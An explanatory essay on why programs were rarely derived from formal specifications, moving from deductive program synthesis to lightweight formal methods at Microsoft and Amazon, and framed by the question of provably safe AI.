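# The specification bottleneck: why programs were rarely derived from formal specifications, and what that means for provably safe AI

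## What a formal specification is, and the plan to derive programs from it

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what the program should do. In deductive synthesis, one of its oldest forms, the description is a formula of logic and the program is extracted from a mathematical proof. Anyone who trusts the formula and the proof can then trust the program without testing it. Researchers have pursued this plan since the late 1960s, but industry has made little use of the results. The reasons matter again because some AI safety researchers now propose to prove that an AI system is safe, which requires first writing a formula for safe behaviour.

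A *formal specification* describes in a logical language what a program must do, but not how to do it. Its *precondition*, P(x), is what the programmer may assume about the input x, and its *postcondition*, R(x, y), is a relation that must hold between x and the output y. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) gives the integer square root as an example. The precondition is that n is a non-negative integer, and the postcondition is that z is an integer with z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². For n = 10, only z = 3 fits, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The specification leaves open whether a program finds z by counting upwards, repeatedly halving an interval, or looking the answer up in a table.

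A program f meets the specification when R(x, f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P(x). The specification allows any behavior on other inputs, so if P excludes negative numbers, a square-root program may crash on −4 and still meet its specification. A specification may also be *partial*, covering only some of the required properties. A common example is memory safety, which requires that the program never read or write memory that does not belong to it.

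### From a proof to a program

*Verification* starts from a finished program f and proves this:

for every x, if P(x), then R(x, f(x)).

Deductive synthesis starts without f and proves that a suitable output always exists:

for every x, if P(x), then there is a y with R(x, y).

The two tasks are closely related. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gave both to a single theorem prover, along with two simpler tasks, and used sorting to explain all four. The simpler tasks are to check whether one list is a sorted version of another, and to determine whether a given list has a sorted version. To answer the latter question, the prover has to build the sorted list, so it acts as a sorting program itself, presumably a slow one. The other two tasks are to determine whether a given program sorts every list and, with no program given, whether every list has a sorted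 version. The right kind of proof that every list has a sorted version contains a sorting program.

The right kind of proof is *constructive*, meaning that it shows how to find the thing it proves exists. Mathematicians often prove that something exists by showing that its absence would lead to a contradiction, and such a proof may give no method for finding it. In *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger (1992) therefore restrict the proof so that every step towards the output corresponds to a computation.

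Their 1978 report contains a proof short enough to follow here in full. The task is integer division. Given i ≥ 0 and j > 0, find a quotient y such that, for some remainder z, i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j.

If y = 0, the equation becomes i = z, and the conditions on z become 0 ≤ i and i < j. The precondition already guarantees 0 ≤ i, so 0 is a correct output whenever i < j.

If the quotient is at least 1, it can be written as y′ + 1. Subtracting j from both sides of i = (y′ + 1)·j + z gives i − j = y′·j + z, which is the original problem with i − j in place of i. Induction lets us assume that div, the program being constructed, already works for smaller inputs. The number i − j is smaller than i because j is positive, and it is not negative when j ≤ i. So when j ≤ i, div(i − j, j) is a correct value for y′, and div(i − j, j) + 1 is a correct output.

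Either i < j or j ≤ i, so the two cases cover everything and the proof is finished. The program is:

div(i, j) = 0 if i < j, and otherwise div(i − j, j) + 1.

Manna and Waldinger build the program piece by piece in an extra column beside the steps of the proof. Joining two cases in the proof adds an "if" to the program, and using induction adds a recursive call. If the column starts with z instead of y, the same proof yields a program for the remainder. The division program is correct, but it is slow because it subtracts j repeatedly, and the specification sets no requirement for speed.

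### Sorting, specified well and badly

Neither kind of proof shows that the formula matches what people want. Checking that is called *validation*, and a theorem prover cannot do it alone because it requires comparing the formula with an intention in somebody's head.

Suppose someone wants a program that takes a list of numbers x and returns a sorted list y, and writes the postcondition "y is in order". A program that always returns the empty list would pass verification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. A synthesis system might well derive this program, since the proof takes only one line, "let y be the empty list". Adding a second clause, "y is a rearrangement of x", fixes the specification, and Manna and Waldinger specify sorting with both clauses.

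The second clause is easy to get slightly wrong. Green asked instead that a number be on the output list exactly when it is on the input list. That condition ignores how many copies there are, so [1, 3] passes as a sorted version of [3, 1, 3]. Green guarded against this by restricting the relation to lists in which no number occurs twice. This restriction is a precondition, so the specification requires nothing for a list with repeats, which is harmless if the program is never given one.

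A specification accepts an output if its formula is true of that output. It is *too weak* if it accepts wrong behaviour and *too strong* if it rejects right behaviour. A *faithful* specification accepts exactly the behaviour people intended. A *vacuous* one accepts everything, so it is as weak as possible. For the input [3, 1, 3] and the desired output [1, 3, 3], the variants compare as follows.

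| Specification | Result for the input [3, 1, 3] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y is in order | accepts the empty list | too weak |
| y is in order and has the same numbers as x, ignoring copies | accepts [1, 3] | too weak |
| y is strictly increasing and a rearrangement of x | rejects [1, 3, 3] | too strong |
| y is in order and a rearrangement of x | accepts only [1, 3, 3] | faithful |
| any postcondition, with a precondition that no list satisfies | accepts everything | vacuous |

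A small mistake can produce a precondition that no list satisfies. For example, an author who wants to allow only non-empty lists without repeats might write the no-repeats condition as "for all positions i and j, the numbers at i and j differ", forgetting to add "unless i = j". The formula then requires each number to differ from itself, which is impossible for any non-empty list. Since the empty list is already excluded, no input satisfies the precondition, and every program meets the specification, including one that never stops.

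A single specification can also accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be in strictly increasing order and to contain the same numbers as the input, ignoring duplicates. It would accept [1, 3], which is missing a 3, and reject the correct output, [1, 3, 3].

Some of these faults are easier to notice than others. Under the "strictly increasing" variant, no correct output exists for [3, 1, 3], so the theorem that synthesis must prove is false and the attempt fails. Mohan, LaFontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Program Synthesis*, count this as an advantage of synthesis, because the failure can lead the user to a corner case that no program could satisfy. A specification that is too weak gives no such warning. It usually makes the proof easier, and synthesis produces the wrong program with a valid proof of correctness. Synthesis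 also doesn't reveal every specification that is too strong. If a specification requires records with equal keys to keep their original order, and no user cares about that order, a program can still meet the requirement, which only excludes other programs that would have served just as well.

Whether a specification is faithful depends on what the person using it intends. A program that tries every rearrangement of a list until it reaches one in order meets the fourth specification in the table, but for 20 different numbers that can take about 2.4 quintillion attempts. The specification is too weak for someone who wants the list sorted today, because it doesn't limit the running time.

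Many papers discuss these faults using the terms "sound" and "complete", but some swap the meanings of the two words. In one paper a sound specification accepts no wrong behaviour, while in another it rejects no right behaviour. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this confusion.

### What the founders promised and what came of it

Two systems of 1969 started the field. Green argued that a test for a correct output is often much easier to construct than the program that produces it, and the whole plan rests on this claim. Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, described a system that turned specifications in logic into LISP programs, which they promised would be "free from logical errors" and need no debugging. In Burstall and Darlington's (1977) method, the user instead writes a simple, "hopefully correct" program, and rules that preserve its meaning turn it into a faster one. MIT's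 *Lecture 25* illustrates the method with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A program that follows this definition literally recomputes the same values many times and takes exponential time. The user introduces a function that returns two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers as a pair, and a few routine rewriting steps then produce a program that takes linear time. Inventing the pair is the hard part, which Burstall and Darlington called the "eureka" step. Manna and Waldinger (1980), in *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis*, the journal version of their 1978 report, combined such rewriting rules with theorem proving and induction in one framework.

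The working systems did much less than this suggests. Green's prover, QA3, wrote a program that puts two numbers in order. For whole lists, Green himself split the job in two, specified a separate function for merging a number into a sorted list, and wrote the induction hypothesis into the question. QA3 still could not find the sorting program in a reasonable time, and succeeded only after he recast the axioms. An early research proposal from SRI, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, called the performance of the first systems "unimpressive" beside that of a human programmer. A decade later Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, had a running system, DEDALUS, but by their own account it could not derive the division program above, and in 1978 the framework that could derive it had no implementation. Burstall and Darlington's rules were also limited. *How powerful are folding/unfolding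 transformations* proves that they cannot turn insertion sort into merge sort, which is much faster for long lists. An MIT lecture attributes the lack of large-scale adoption to difficulty of use. Users often cannot tell which rule to apply next, a derivation can take a very large number of steps, and each new subject area needs new rules. The successes the lecture lists are specialised. The Kestrel Institute derived high-performance schedulers. Spiral, a system built for signal processing, generates code that in many domains outperforms what performance experts write by hand, using rules that its designers tailored to very narrow domains. The lecture also calls Fiat, a more recent system built on the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), promising.

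The reasons in MIT's account all concern the derivation rather than the writing of the specification. Other explanations start with the specification, and together they suggest three possible barriers. A complete specification may have been about as hard to write as the program, contrary to what Green expected. The specifications people wrote may have contained errors like those in the sorting examples, and any program derived from them would have the same errors. The proofs may also have taken too much skilled labour. Better theorem provers would reduce the labour of proof, but they would not make specifications easier to write or correct the errors in them.

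## The view that specifying is as hard as programming

Sceptics doubt Green's claim that tests are easier to write than programs, at least for most of the software people pay for. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted widely on US defence projects, bluntly expressed this doubt in 1985, when he resigned from a government panel on computing for President Reagan's missile defence programme. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation, including one on automatic programming, then a common name for program synthesis.

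Parnas traced the phrase "automatic programming" to a 1940s paper about what we now call an assembler. The programmer wrote a short code such as CLA, and the machine punched the right holes in paper tape. Later the phrase meant compiling FORTRAN or ALGOL. He concluded that it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Anyone hoping for more faced a dilemma. If a specification describes an algorithm, writing it is programming. If it gives no hint of the algorithm, as Manna and Waldinger wanted, the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient". People also make mistakes in such specifications, as they do in programs.

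Parnas had practical experience with formal specifications. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild a real-time program using the methods academics recommended, including a precise formal specification for each module. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still running in 1985. He reported that his team could write the specifications, but that every part of the method was harder than it sounded.

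### The sceptics' four arguments

*Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1988) makes the strongest argument for this view, which is that real requirements cannot be complete at the start. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992), a longer survey, gives the example of a cash machine. One sentence can describe a withdrawal: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and an amount, and takes the cash. A complete specification also has to fix the layout of every screen, the response time, and how the password file is protected from the bank's own staff. It has to list every error that the customer, the machine, the central computer or the communication lines can produce, with the right response to each. Settling these cases is most of the work of programming a cash machine.

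A human programmer fills such gaps in good faith, but a synthesis system may exploit them, as in the sorting example where it returns the empty list. Rich and Waters compare requirements to contracts, which work only while both parties cooperate, and they see no practical limit to what one would have to write down to bind an adversary. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, a recent essay by a researcher from the Fiat project, accepts that a specification must bind an adversary, and advises a company to imagine that its biggest competitor may write any program that meets the specification. Both sides therefore agree on how complete a specification has to be, but disagree about whether anyone can write one.

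For some parts of a system, the specification may even be harder to write than the program. A programmer needs only one acceptable screen layout, but a faithful specification needs a criterion that separates all acceptable layouts from all unacceptable ones. A specification that described one particular layout would be too strong, because it would rule out the other acceptable ones.

Nobody can write a specification until its terms are defined. The square-root formula uses only multiplication and order, which a prover can get from a standard library, but an accounting system needs axioms for invoices and tax years. Barstow, in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, studied software that interprets measurements from oil wells and concluded that knowledge of the task domain matters at least as much as deduction and programming knowledge. Flener, in *Achievements and Prospects of Program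 Synthesis*, wrote that KIDS, a system from the Kestrel Institute, could discharge its proof obligations automatically only if somebody had formalised the whole application domain, which he called an often daunting task. Parnas thought this task was impossible for missile defence, because nobody could know in advance what the enemy's decoys would look like.

The history of Robert Balzer's group at the University of Southern California shows how much of the difficulty lies before the derivation starts. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985), Balzer wrote that automatic programming needs both an automatic compiler and a way to acquire the specification. His group had first tried to start from informal descriptions. According to Flener, it put great effort into this before switching to the design of Gist, a formal language in which people would write the specification themselves.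 Gist was ambitious too, and Rich and Waters reported in 1992 that nobody had yet built a complete compiler for it.

Few people can read or write the notation. Rich and Waters wrote one small task in several languages: read a string as a number in base 8, allow blanks around it, and return −1 if the string is anything else. Their Pascal program takes 17 lines of simple loops. Their logical specification takes ten lines with nested quantifiers, and they admit it is "far from obvious" that the formula forces the output to be the value of the number. Their English version takes two sentences, but leaves open whether a minus sign may come first and what happens if the number is too large. So the logic is shorter than the program here and still harder to understand. Flener predicted that the input language will always be the bottleneck for acceptance, since most professional programmers don't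 want to retrain in logic. This seems the weakest of the four arguments to me​​​​​​​

People can learn a notation. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, calls writing good specifications a skill that engineers have to develop, just as they once learned to code.

The last argument is that requirements change. Brooks (1986) made it famous in *No Silver Bullet*. He thought that the hardest part of building software is deciding what to build, and that a client, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Users of a successful program then ask for more, and the machines it runs on wear out. Even a tiny change can force others. In the base-8 task, if the user later decides to allow a minus sign, −1 becomes a legitimate answer and can no longer signal an error.

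Changing requirements make more work for ordinary programmers too, so they count against specifications only where specifications add to that work. A team that verifies its program has to update the specification, the program and the proof. If synthesis worked as its founders hoped, the team would only have to update the specification and run the system again, a benefit Flener lists. Wayne adds that early experiments only postpone the use of formal methods, since a team that has finished experimenting presumably knows what its customer wants.

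### Two tasks written out both ways

The completeness argument is easiest to judge on small examples. Recall the postcondition for the integer square root:

z² ≤ n < (z + 1)².

A fast program keeps two bounds, `low` and `high`, with the root between them, and halves the gap until the bounds are neighbours:

```
low = 0
high = n + 1
while high − low > 1:
    mid = (low + high) div 2
    if mid² ≤ n:  low = mid
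    else:         high = mid
return low
```

The specification is one line and the program is seven. A reader can check the specification at a glance, but has to think about why the loop stops and why the answer is `low` rather than `high`. The specification also doesn't contain the idea of halving. Flener shows how Manna and Waldinger's method derives it for square roots of fractions by combining the goal with a second copy of itself.

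Now take a shop's shipping prices. Orders of 50 euros or more ship free within the country. Other domestic parcels cost 5 euros up to 2 kg and 9 euros above that. Parcels abroad cost 15 euros up to 2 kg and 25 euros above. The postcondition is:

```
home and total ≥ 50                   →  price = 0
home and total < 50 and weight ≤ 2    →  price = 5
home and total < 50 and weight > 2    →  price = 9
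abroad and weight ≤ 2                 →  price = 15
abroad and weight > 2                 →  price = 25
```

And the program is:

```
if home and total ≥ 50:   return 0
if home and weight ≤ 2:   return 5
if home:                  return 9
if weight ≤ 2:            return 15
return 25
```

The program has the same five cases as the specification, but is slightly shorter because each line can rely on the earlier conditions having failed. A proof that the two agree would catch a copying error, but if the author misread the price list, both versions would probably contain the mistake. Writing the specification can also introduce new errors. If its author writes "weight < 2" instead of "weight ≤ 2" in the fourth line, it sets no price for a foreign parcel of exactly 2 kg, so a program could charge any amount for one and still meet the specification.

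The price list can't be reduced to a shorter rule, because people at the shop chose the numbers. Brooks argued that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary in this way, since programs have to conform to human institutions and to other systems. Where that is true, the sceptics are right about how long the specification has to be.

### When a specification is shorter

Two simple constructions show where a difference in length can come from. Any program f yields a specification, y = f(x), which is only a few symbols longer than f. In the other direction, take any specification that a computer can test on a given input and output. The program "try every possible output in turn and return the first one that passes" meets it whenever a suitable output exists, and this program is only a line or so longer than the specification. So the shortest testable specification of a function and its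 shortest program have nearly the same length, if speed doesn't matter. (The argument fails for conditions that no computer can test in general, such as that two programs behave alike on every input.)

The square root example confirms this. "Count upwards from 0 until (z + 1)² is greater than n, and return z" is a correct program about as short as the specification. For n = 10¹² it takes a million steps, while the halving program's six extra lines reduce that to about 40. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* draws a similar conclusion from experience, and predicts that the gap between specification and code will be widest in fields where programmers work hardest on performance.

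A specification is therefore much shorter than a program when checking an answer is easier than finding one quickly. This is typical of timetabling and other constraint problems. Flener gives the example of choosing at most K edges of a network so that no two chosen edges meet and every other edge touches a chosen one. The specification takes a few lines of logic, but finding such a set can take a very long search. Multi-tac, a system built at NASA, turned this specification and some sample networks into a search program. In three experiments, its programs beat at least one of two programs written by competent programmers.

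Specifying is also easier when a simple, slow program can serve as the specification, like the definition of the Fibonacci numbers that Burstall and Darlington's method speeds up. The author then needs no new notation and can test the specification by running it. This doesn't help in the shipping example, because the obvious program is already fast.

Many programs may share one domain theory. Suppose the theory takes D lines, and each program takes p lines by hand or s lines as a specification that uses the theory. For k programs, specifying needs less text when D + ks < kp, which means k > D/(p − s) if s is smaller than p. A 5,000-line theory that saves 50 lines per program reduces the total text once more than 100 programs use it. If s equals p, as with shipping prices, the theory never reduces the total. A shared theory was worthwhile for NASA's Amphion, which assembled programs for planetary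 scientists from an existing library of routines. Brooks accepted that program generators work well for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts have explicit rules for choosing among known methods. He regarded such neat problems as exceptions, though he gave no count.

### Whether this explains the low adoption

Even if the sceptics are right about cash machines and price lists, weak theorem provers may also have kept industry away. Tasks with short, agreed specifications can test this, because the difficulty of specifying can't be the obstacle there. Sorting is one such task, and Green's prover could not derive a sorting program unaided. Rich and Waters explain that such searches fail because many rules apply at every step, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With ten choices per step, a proof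 of 20 steps is one path among 10²⁰. Systems could ask the user for guidance, but people who want to avoid programming probably want to avoid theorem proving too. Flener likewise calls automated theorem proving the bottleneck of deductive synthesis. For the early decades, weak provers are enough to explain why programs were rarely derived from specifications, however hard the specifications were to write.

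Besides finding a proof, the search had to produce a fast program. Rich and Waters point out that a theorem prover has no bias towards the proof that yields an efficient program. In KIDS, the user had to choose the speed-up steps and their order, and Flener reports that this became the system's bottleneck because it took an expert. The language SETL lets programmers describe computations with sets and leave the data structures to the compiler. Its programs can be compact and readable, but the compiler was only moderately successful at producing fast code. This weakens half of Parnas's dilemma, because the programs he calls "woefully inefficient" are those produced by the search methods of his time, and those methods can improve. His other objection, that some specifications are simply programs, doesn't depend on technology.

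Industry also had cheaper ways to get much of what synthesis offered. Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, and he expected later improvements in notation to bring smaller gains because the largest had already been made. He thought buying software mattered even more. In 1960 the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 machine could not, so the company changed its payroll procedure to fit a standard package and avoided both specifying and programming. On reliability, Wayne argues that tests, types and careful review make most software correct enough with a fraction of the effort that proof takes.

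SQL, the standard language for database queries, is evidence against the sceptics' view. A query describes which records the user wants, and the database engine decides how to find them. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* treats such queries as specifications, and programmers write them every day. They succeed under the conditions above: the theory of tables serves a huge number of programs, and the fast way to find the records is often far more complicated than the query. Parnas's worry about speed still applies to a lesser degree, since expert users spend a lot of time tuning queries. Flener suggests that successes like this rarely count in favour of synthesis because people use the word "synthesis" for whatever nobody can compile yet, and call a method a compiler once it works. He also argues that formal specifications are already programs, because somebody still has to check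 them informally against what people want. He takes this as a reason for optimism, since programmers have accepted new languages before.

If weak provers were the main obstacle to verified and synthesised software, then as provers improve, such software should spread to every kind of task, whereas if specifying was the main obstacle, it should spread mainly where people can easily state what they want. Wayne's account favours the second prediction. He dates the change in provers to around 2006, when Microsoft released Z3, a logic solver that made many simple proofs trivial. Many of the more recent successes he sees, such as the C compiler CompCert, are in tasks where the goal is easy to express formally. CompCert's specification is roughly that it never mistranslates a program. The evidence is mixed, though. Errors in a compiler can affect every program it compiles, so people had an unusually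 strong reason to prove one correct. Wayne also still considers proofs very hard, and the SQL essay names the performance of automated reasoning tools as a major bottleneck today.

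## The view that partial specifications are enough

In *Lightweight formal methods*, Jackson and Wing (1996) accepted the sceptics' point that complete specifications usually cost too much, and recommended writing partial ones. From decades of experience with interactive theorem provers, they estimated that a proof usually costs about ten times as much as the specification, and that the specification alone often costs more than a project can afford. They expected companies to adopt formal methods only once formalisation brought immediate benefits without a further large investment in proof. Outside safety-critical work, they gave up the goal of proving programs correct and aimed to find serious design errors while those were still cheap to fix.

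Lightweight formal methods apply formal techniques to selected properties or parts of a system to get useful results quickly. Jackson and Wing wanted specifications to describe only part of a system. The people writing them should decide which risks justify the effort, and know before they start where the specification will fall short. Jackson and Wing also wanted less expressive languages. Many users of Z, a notation based on set theory, treated it as general mathematics, and tools can analyse very little of what people write in such a general language. A large system would then need several partial specifications of its different aspects, and Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood well how to combine them.

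Jackson and Wing's most controversial proposal was to accept partial analysis, which looks for errors but may never prove that none remain. Critics said that this reduces analysis to testing. They replied that testing can't show the absence of bugs, but its worse flaw is that it often misses bugs that are present. Tests sample a tiny fraction of the possible cases, while a *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can reach, can cover an enormous number of them. Since most specifications contain errors, Jackson and Wing thought it better to find errors reliably than to find proofs.

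### Where the savings come from

Some properties are the same for every program. "No read outside an array" means that whenever a program reads a[i], the following holds:

0 ≤ i < length of a.

A toolmaker writes this formula once, and the tool applies it to every read in every program, so the programmer writes no specification at all. As with a domain theory, the work of writing the formula is spread over all the programs. The formula is also easy to validate, because almost nobody wants a program to read outside its arrays. There is no such shared formula for a shop's shipping prices.

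Other properties are specific to one system, and engineers save work on these by describing a small model of the design instead of the code. Suppose a model has three servers with six possible states each, and a network with four. That makes 6³ × 4 = 864 combinations, and a computer can check a property in all of them almost instantly. Ten servers give about 242 million combinations, which is still feasible, but twenty give about 15 quadrillion. Engineers therefore check small configurations exhaustively and hope that a design fault affecting twenty servers would also show up with three. Within a small configuration, the checker can cover event sequences of any length because it records which states it has already visited.

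### A memory-safe program with the wrong answer

The following program should return the highest of n temperature readings from a freezer, where n is at least 1:

```
best = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] > best:  best = a[i]
    i = i + 1
return best
```

If n is the length of the array, the program never reads outside it. The variable i starts at 0 and only grows, so 0 ≤ i. The program reads a[i] only inside the loop, before it increases i, so i < n.

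For the readings [−18, −21, −19], the program returns 0, although the correct answer is −18. The programmer started `best` at 0, forgetting that every reading in a freezer may be negative. The proof can't reveal this mistake because it doesn't involve `best`, and it would still hold if the comparison were reversed.

| Property | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Every read stays inside the array | Yes, for arrays of any length and content |
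| n is the true length of the array | No, the proof assumes it, so someone has to check every caller |
| The program stops | No, the proof still holds without the line `i = i + 1`, when the loop runs forever |
| The result is the highest reading | No |
| The program is fast enough | No |

A functional specification would catch the error. It could require that the result be one of the readings and that no reading be higher. Specifying a maximum is easy, but someone has to write a different specification for each function in the program.

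### Rules that many drivers share

Microsoft used shared properties to check Windows device drivers, the programs through which the operating system controls hardware such as disks and keyboards. Drivers run in the core of the operating system, and *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. Microsoft's tool, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), checks rules about how drivers may call the operating system. One rule concerns spin locks, which stop two parts of a system from using the same data at once. A driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock, so the rule needs only two states, locked and unlocked, and an error for any call made in the wrong state.

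SDV can check this rule on a large driver because it ignores nearly everything else. In a driver of 100,000 lines, tracking whether the lock is held at each line gives only about 200,000 states. But this simplified version of the driver can take paths that the real one can't. Suppose the driver acquires the lock if x > 0, and later releases it if x > 0. If SDV ignores x, it finds a path that releases the lock without acquiring it. It then checks this path against the real code, where x would have to be both positive and not positive. So it adds "x > 0" to the facts it tracks and tries again.

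Driver developers had no specification to write, but Microsoft's team spent more than three years on the first 60 or so rules. Experts on the Windows kernel often disagreed about the details of power management and of devices that users plug in and out. The team showed them SDV's error reports, revised the rules, and repeated this many times. When the team ran SDV on 126 drivers, all in use for years, it reported 206 defects. The team investigated 65 of these with the drivers' developers and found that 53 were real. The other 12 were false alarms. The team traced such alarms mainly to the rules or to SDV's hand-written model of Windows. So even when thousands of programs share a specification and its writers can consult the people who built the system, the specification needs a lot of debugging.

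Writing the rules became easier. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011), a retrospective on SDV and its analysis engine, quotes a senior manager's early complaint that "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." Microsoft then wrote guidelines and trained others to write rules. The version released with Windows 7 in 2009 had more than 210 rules. Verification experts wrote 60 of them, and software engineers and interns with no experience in formal verification wrote or revised the rest. Microsoft ran this version on its own drivers and sample drivers after running all its other tools, and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

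Microsoft's designers wrote the rules for a new driver interface while they were still designing it, and if a rule was awkward to express, they tried to change the interface. Someone who formalises a tax code can't change the law to make it easier to express. SDV's model of Windows still took a lot of work to write, and *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* describes a later method that infers likely assumptions about a driver's surroundings instead. The method found over a hundred confirmed defects at Microsoft.

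Astrée, an analyser that Airbus has used on flight-control code, requires even less from its users. It looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero and reads outside an array, which the toolmakers can define once from the rules of the programming language. The main remaining difficulty is false alarms, and Ball and colleagues cite Astrée as evidence that toolmakers can reduce these to a manageable number by tuning an analyser to one kind of program, in this case numerical code. A clean result means that the code has none of these run-time errors, but the code could still turn the aircraft the wrong way.

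### Design models written by engineers

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, wanted to check properties that no toolmaker could supply, because they depend on how a particular service copies and stores data. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how the company used TLA+, a language for specifying designs with sets and logic. An engineer first states a property that must always hold, for example that the system never loses committed data. The engineer then describes a simplified design and the events it has to handle, such as crashed servers and network errors. A model checker searches for any order of events that breaks the property.

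The engineers who used TLA+ wrote the specifications themselves, and got useful results within two to three weeks of starting to learn the language. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, an earlier version of the same account, list what they specified and found:

| System and part | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
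| S3, moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database), copying data between servers | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks), volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, shared data structure | 223 | more confidence, but missed a bug |
| Lock manager, copying data between servers | 318 | 1 bug, and support for an optimisation |

These specifications come to about 3,000 lines and exposed ten bugs in the original designs. One of the DynamoDB bugs could have lost customers' data, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps. Even with two possible events at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, so a test would be very unlikely to trigger the bug by chance.

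The engineers missed the bug in the lock manager because they had not checked *liveness*, the requirement that the system eventually do what it should. A system that has stopped forever never loses data, so it satisfies the safety property. There was nothing in the output to show that the check was too weak.

TLA+ also leaves a gap between the design and the code. When engineers asked how they could know that the code implements the verified design, Amazon's answer was "we do not know". *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) describes a partial remedy called PObserve, a tool AWS has had since 2023 that compares logs from a running system with the behaviour its specification allows. It can reveal a mismatch only in behaviour that the logs record.

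According to the 2025 account, many engineers also struggled to learn TLA+ as AWS extended formal methods beyond the first teams, because the language looks more like mathematics than programming. Perhaps the early users who needed only two to three weeks were unusually keen. The later engineers' trouble supports Flener's prediction that programmers would resist logical notation, but AWS could solve much of it by changing the notation. Since 2019, AWS has developed another language, P, in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages.

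### Checking the code against a simpler program

Amazon checked the code itself for ShardStore, a program that stores S3 customers' data on disks. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes using *reference models* as specifications. These are much simpler programs with the same interface as the real one. ShardStore's index, for example, is a complicated structure spread across a disk, while its reference model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. The tests apply the same random sequence of operations to both and compare the results. After a simulated crash the real program may have lost some recent data, so Amazon's team extended the models to define which losses are acceptable.

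The reference models take 450 lines, about 1% of the 44,048 lines in ShardStore. As with the Fibonacci numbers, a simple program can serve as the specification, because most of ShardStore's complexity comes from making it fast and able to survive crashes. The checks add another 8,400 lines. Two formal-methods experts worked on the models and checks full-time for nine months, and a third joined for three. Ordinary engineers on the team then took over most of the work. Slides with the same title report that a third of the engineers had written new models or checks.

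The checks stopped 16 bugs from reaching customers. One would have lost data only if a crash destroyed one page of a disk but not the page before it, and a random identifier then matched a marker in the file format. Two of the 16 were in the reference models, so 450 lines of specification still contained errors. Comparing the models with the real program exposed them.

Random tests can miss bugs even at Amazon, which runs tens of millions of test sequences before each release. In one case, every test used such a large cache that the program never had to fetch a missing item, so the tests missed a bug in the code that does this. A reviewer found it by reading the code. The team left performance and availability to other methods, and had found no good automated way to test crashes during simultaneous operations. They were still working on message parsing, request routing and business logic.

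Complete proofs exist for some systems, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, but Bornholt and colleagues considered full verification impractical for a storage system as large and complex as ShardStore. In a blog post about the project, AWS gave the usual reasons, that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them. Verified storage systems have needed three to ten times as much specification and proof as code, while ShardStore's models and checks amount to 20% of its code. VeriBetrKV, a similar verified program, has seven lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, ShardStore would need about 308,000 lines of proof, which the team would have to update as the code changed.

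### Whether the remaining failures matter more

People buy software for what it does, which shared rules barely cover. Ball and colleagues write that SDV does not try to check whether a driver performs any useful function. A printer driver that prints only blank pages could obey every rule. SDV also assumes that the driver is memory-safe, examines only one thread of execution at a time, and can't check that a driver eventually completes requests from Windows. The 85% estimate doesn't settle how much the rules matter, because it covers driver bugs of every kind and leaves out software that keeps running but gives wrong results. Microsoft's and Amazon's figures count the bugs that engineers found, but measuring the share of failures that partial specifications prevent would also require counting the failures that remained.

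Practitioners reply that a check only has to bring enough benefit to justify the effort. The 270 driver bugs are good evidence for this, since they were found after Microsoft's other tools had already been used. Amazon reported in 2015 that TLA+ had added significant value on all ten systems where engineers had used it, and that managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans. According to AWS slides from 2023, the company's code repositories contained more than 100 TLA+ models. The specifications have also helped make some systems faster. AWS engineers used a model of a database protocol to find a way to cut the communication needed to commit a transaction from 2 network round trips to 1.5, without losing any safety property.

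These reports come from people who built or promoted the methods, and they don't compare teams that used them with teams that spent the same time on more testing. Still, both companies kept paying for the work over many years, which they had little reason to do if it found nothing. The methods have not become routine everywhere. According to the 2025 account, the main barriers are still the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise, and many experienced developers who join AWS don't know even its lighter testing methods. AWS reserves formal proof for a few places where an error would be especially harmful, such as Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, and the boundary that separates customers' virtual machines from the computers they run on.

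The objection is strongest against properties that all programs share. ShardStore's checks, however, cover its main function, which is to return the data that a customer stored. A team can check a program's main function this way if it can write a much simpler program that gives the same results. The sceptics' point about cash machines and price lists still applies, because a much simpler program may not exist for them.

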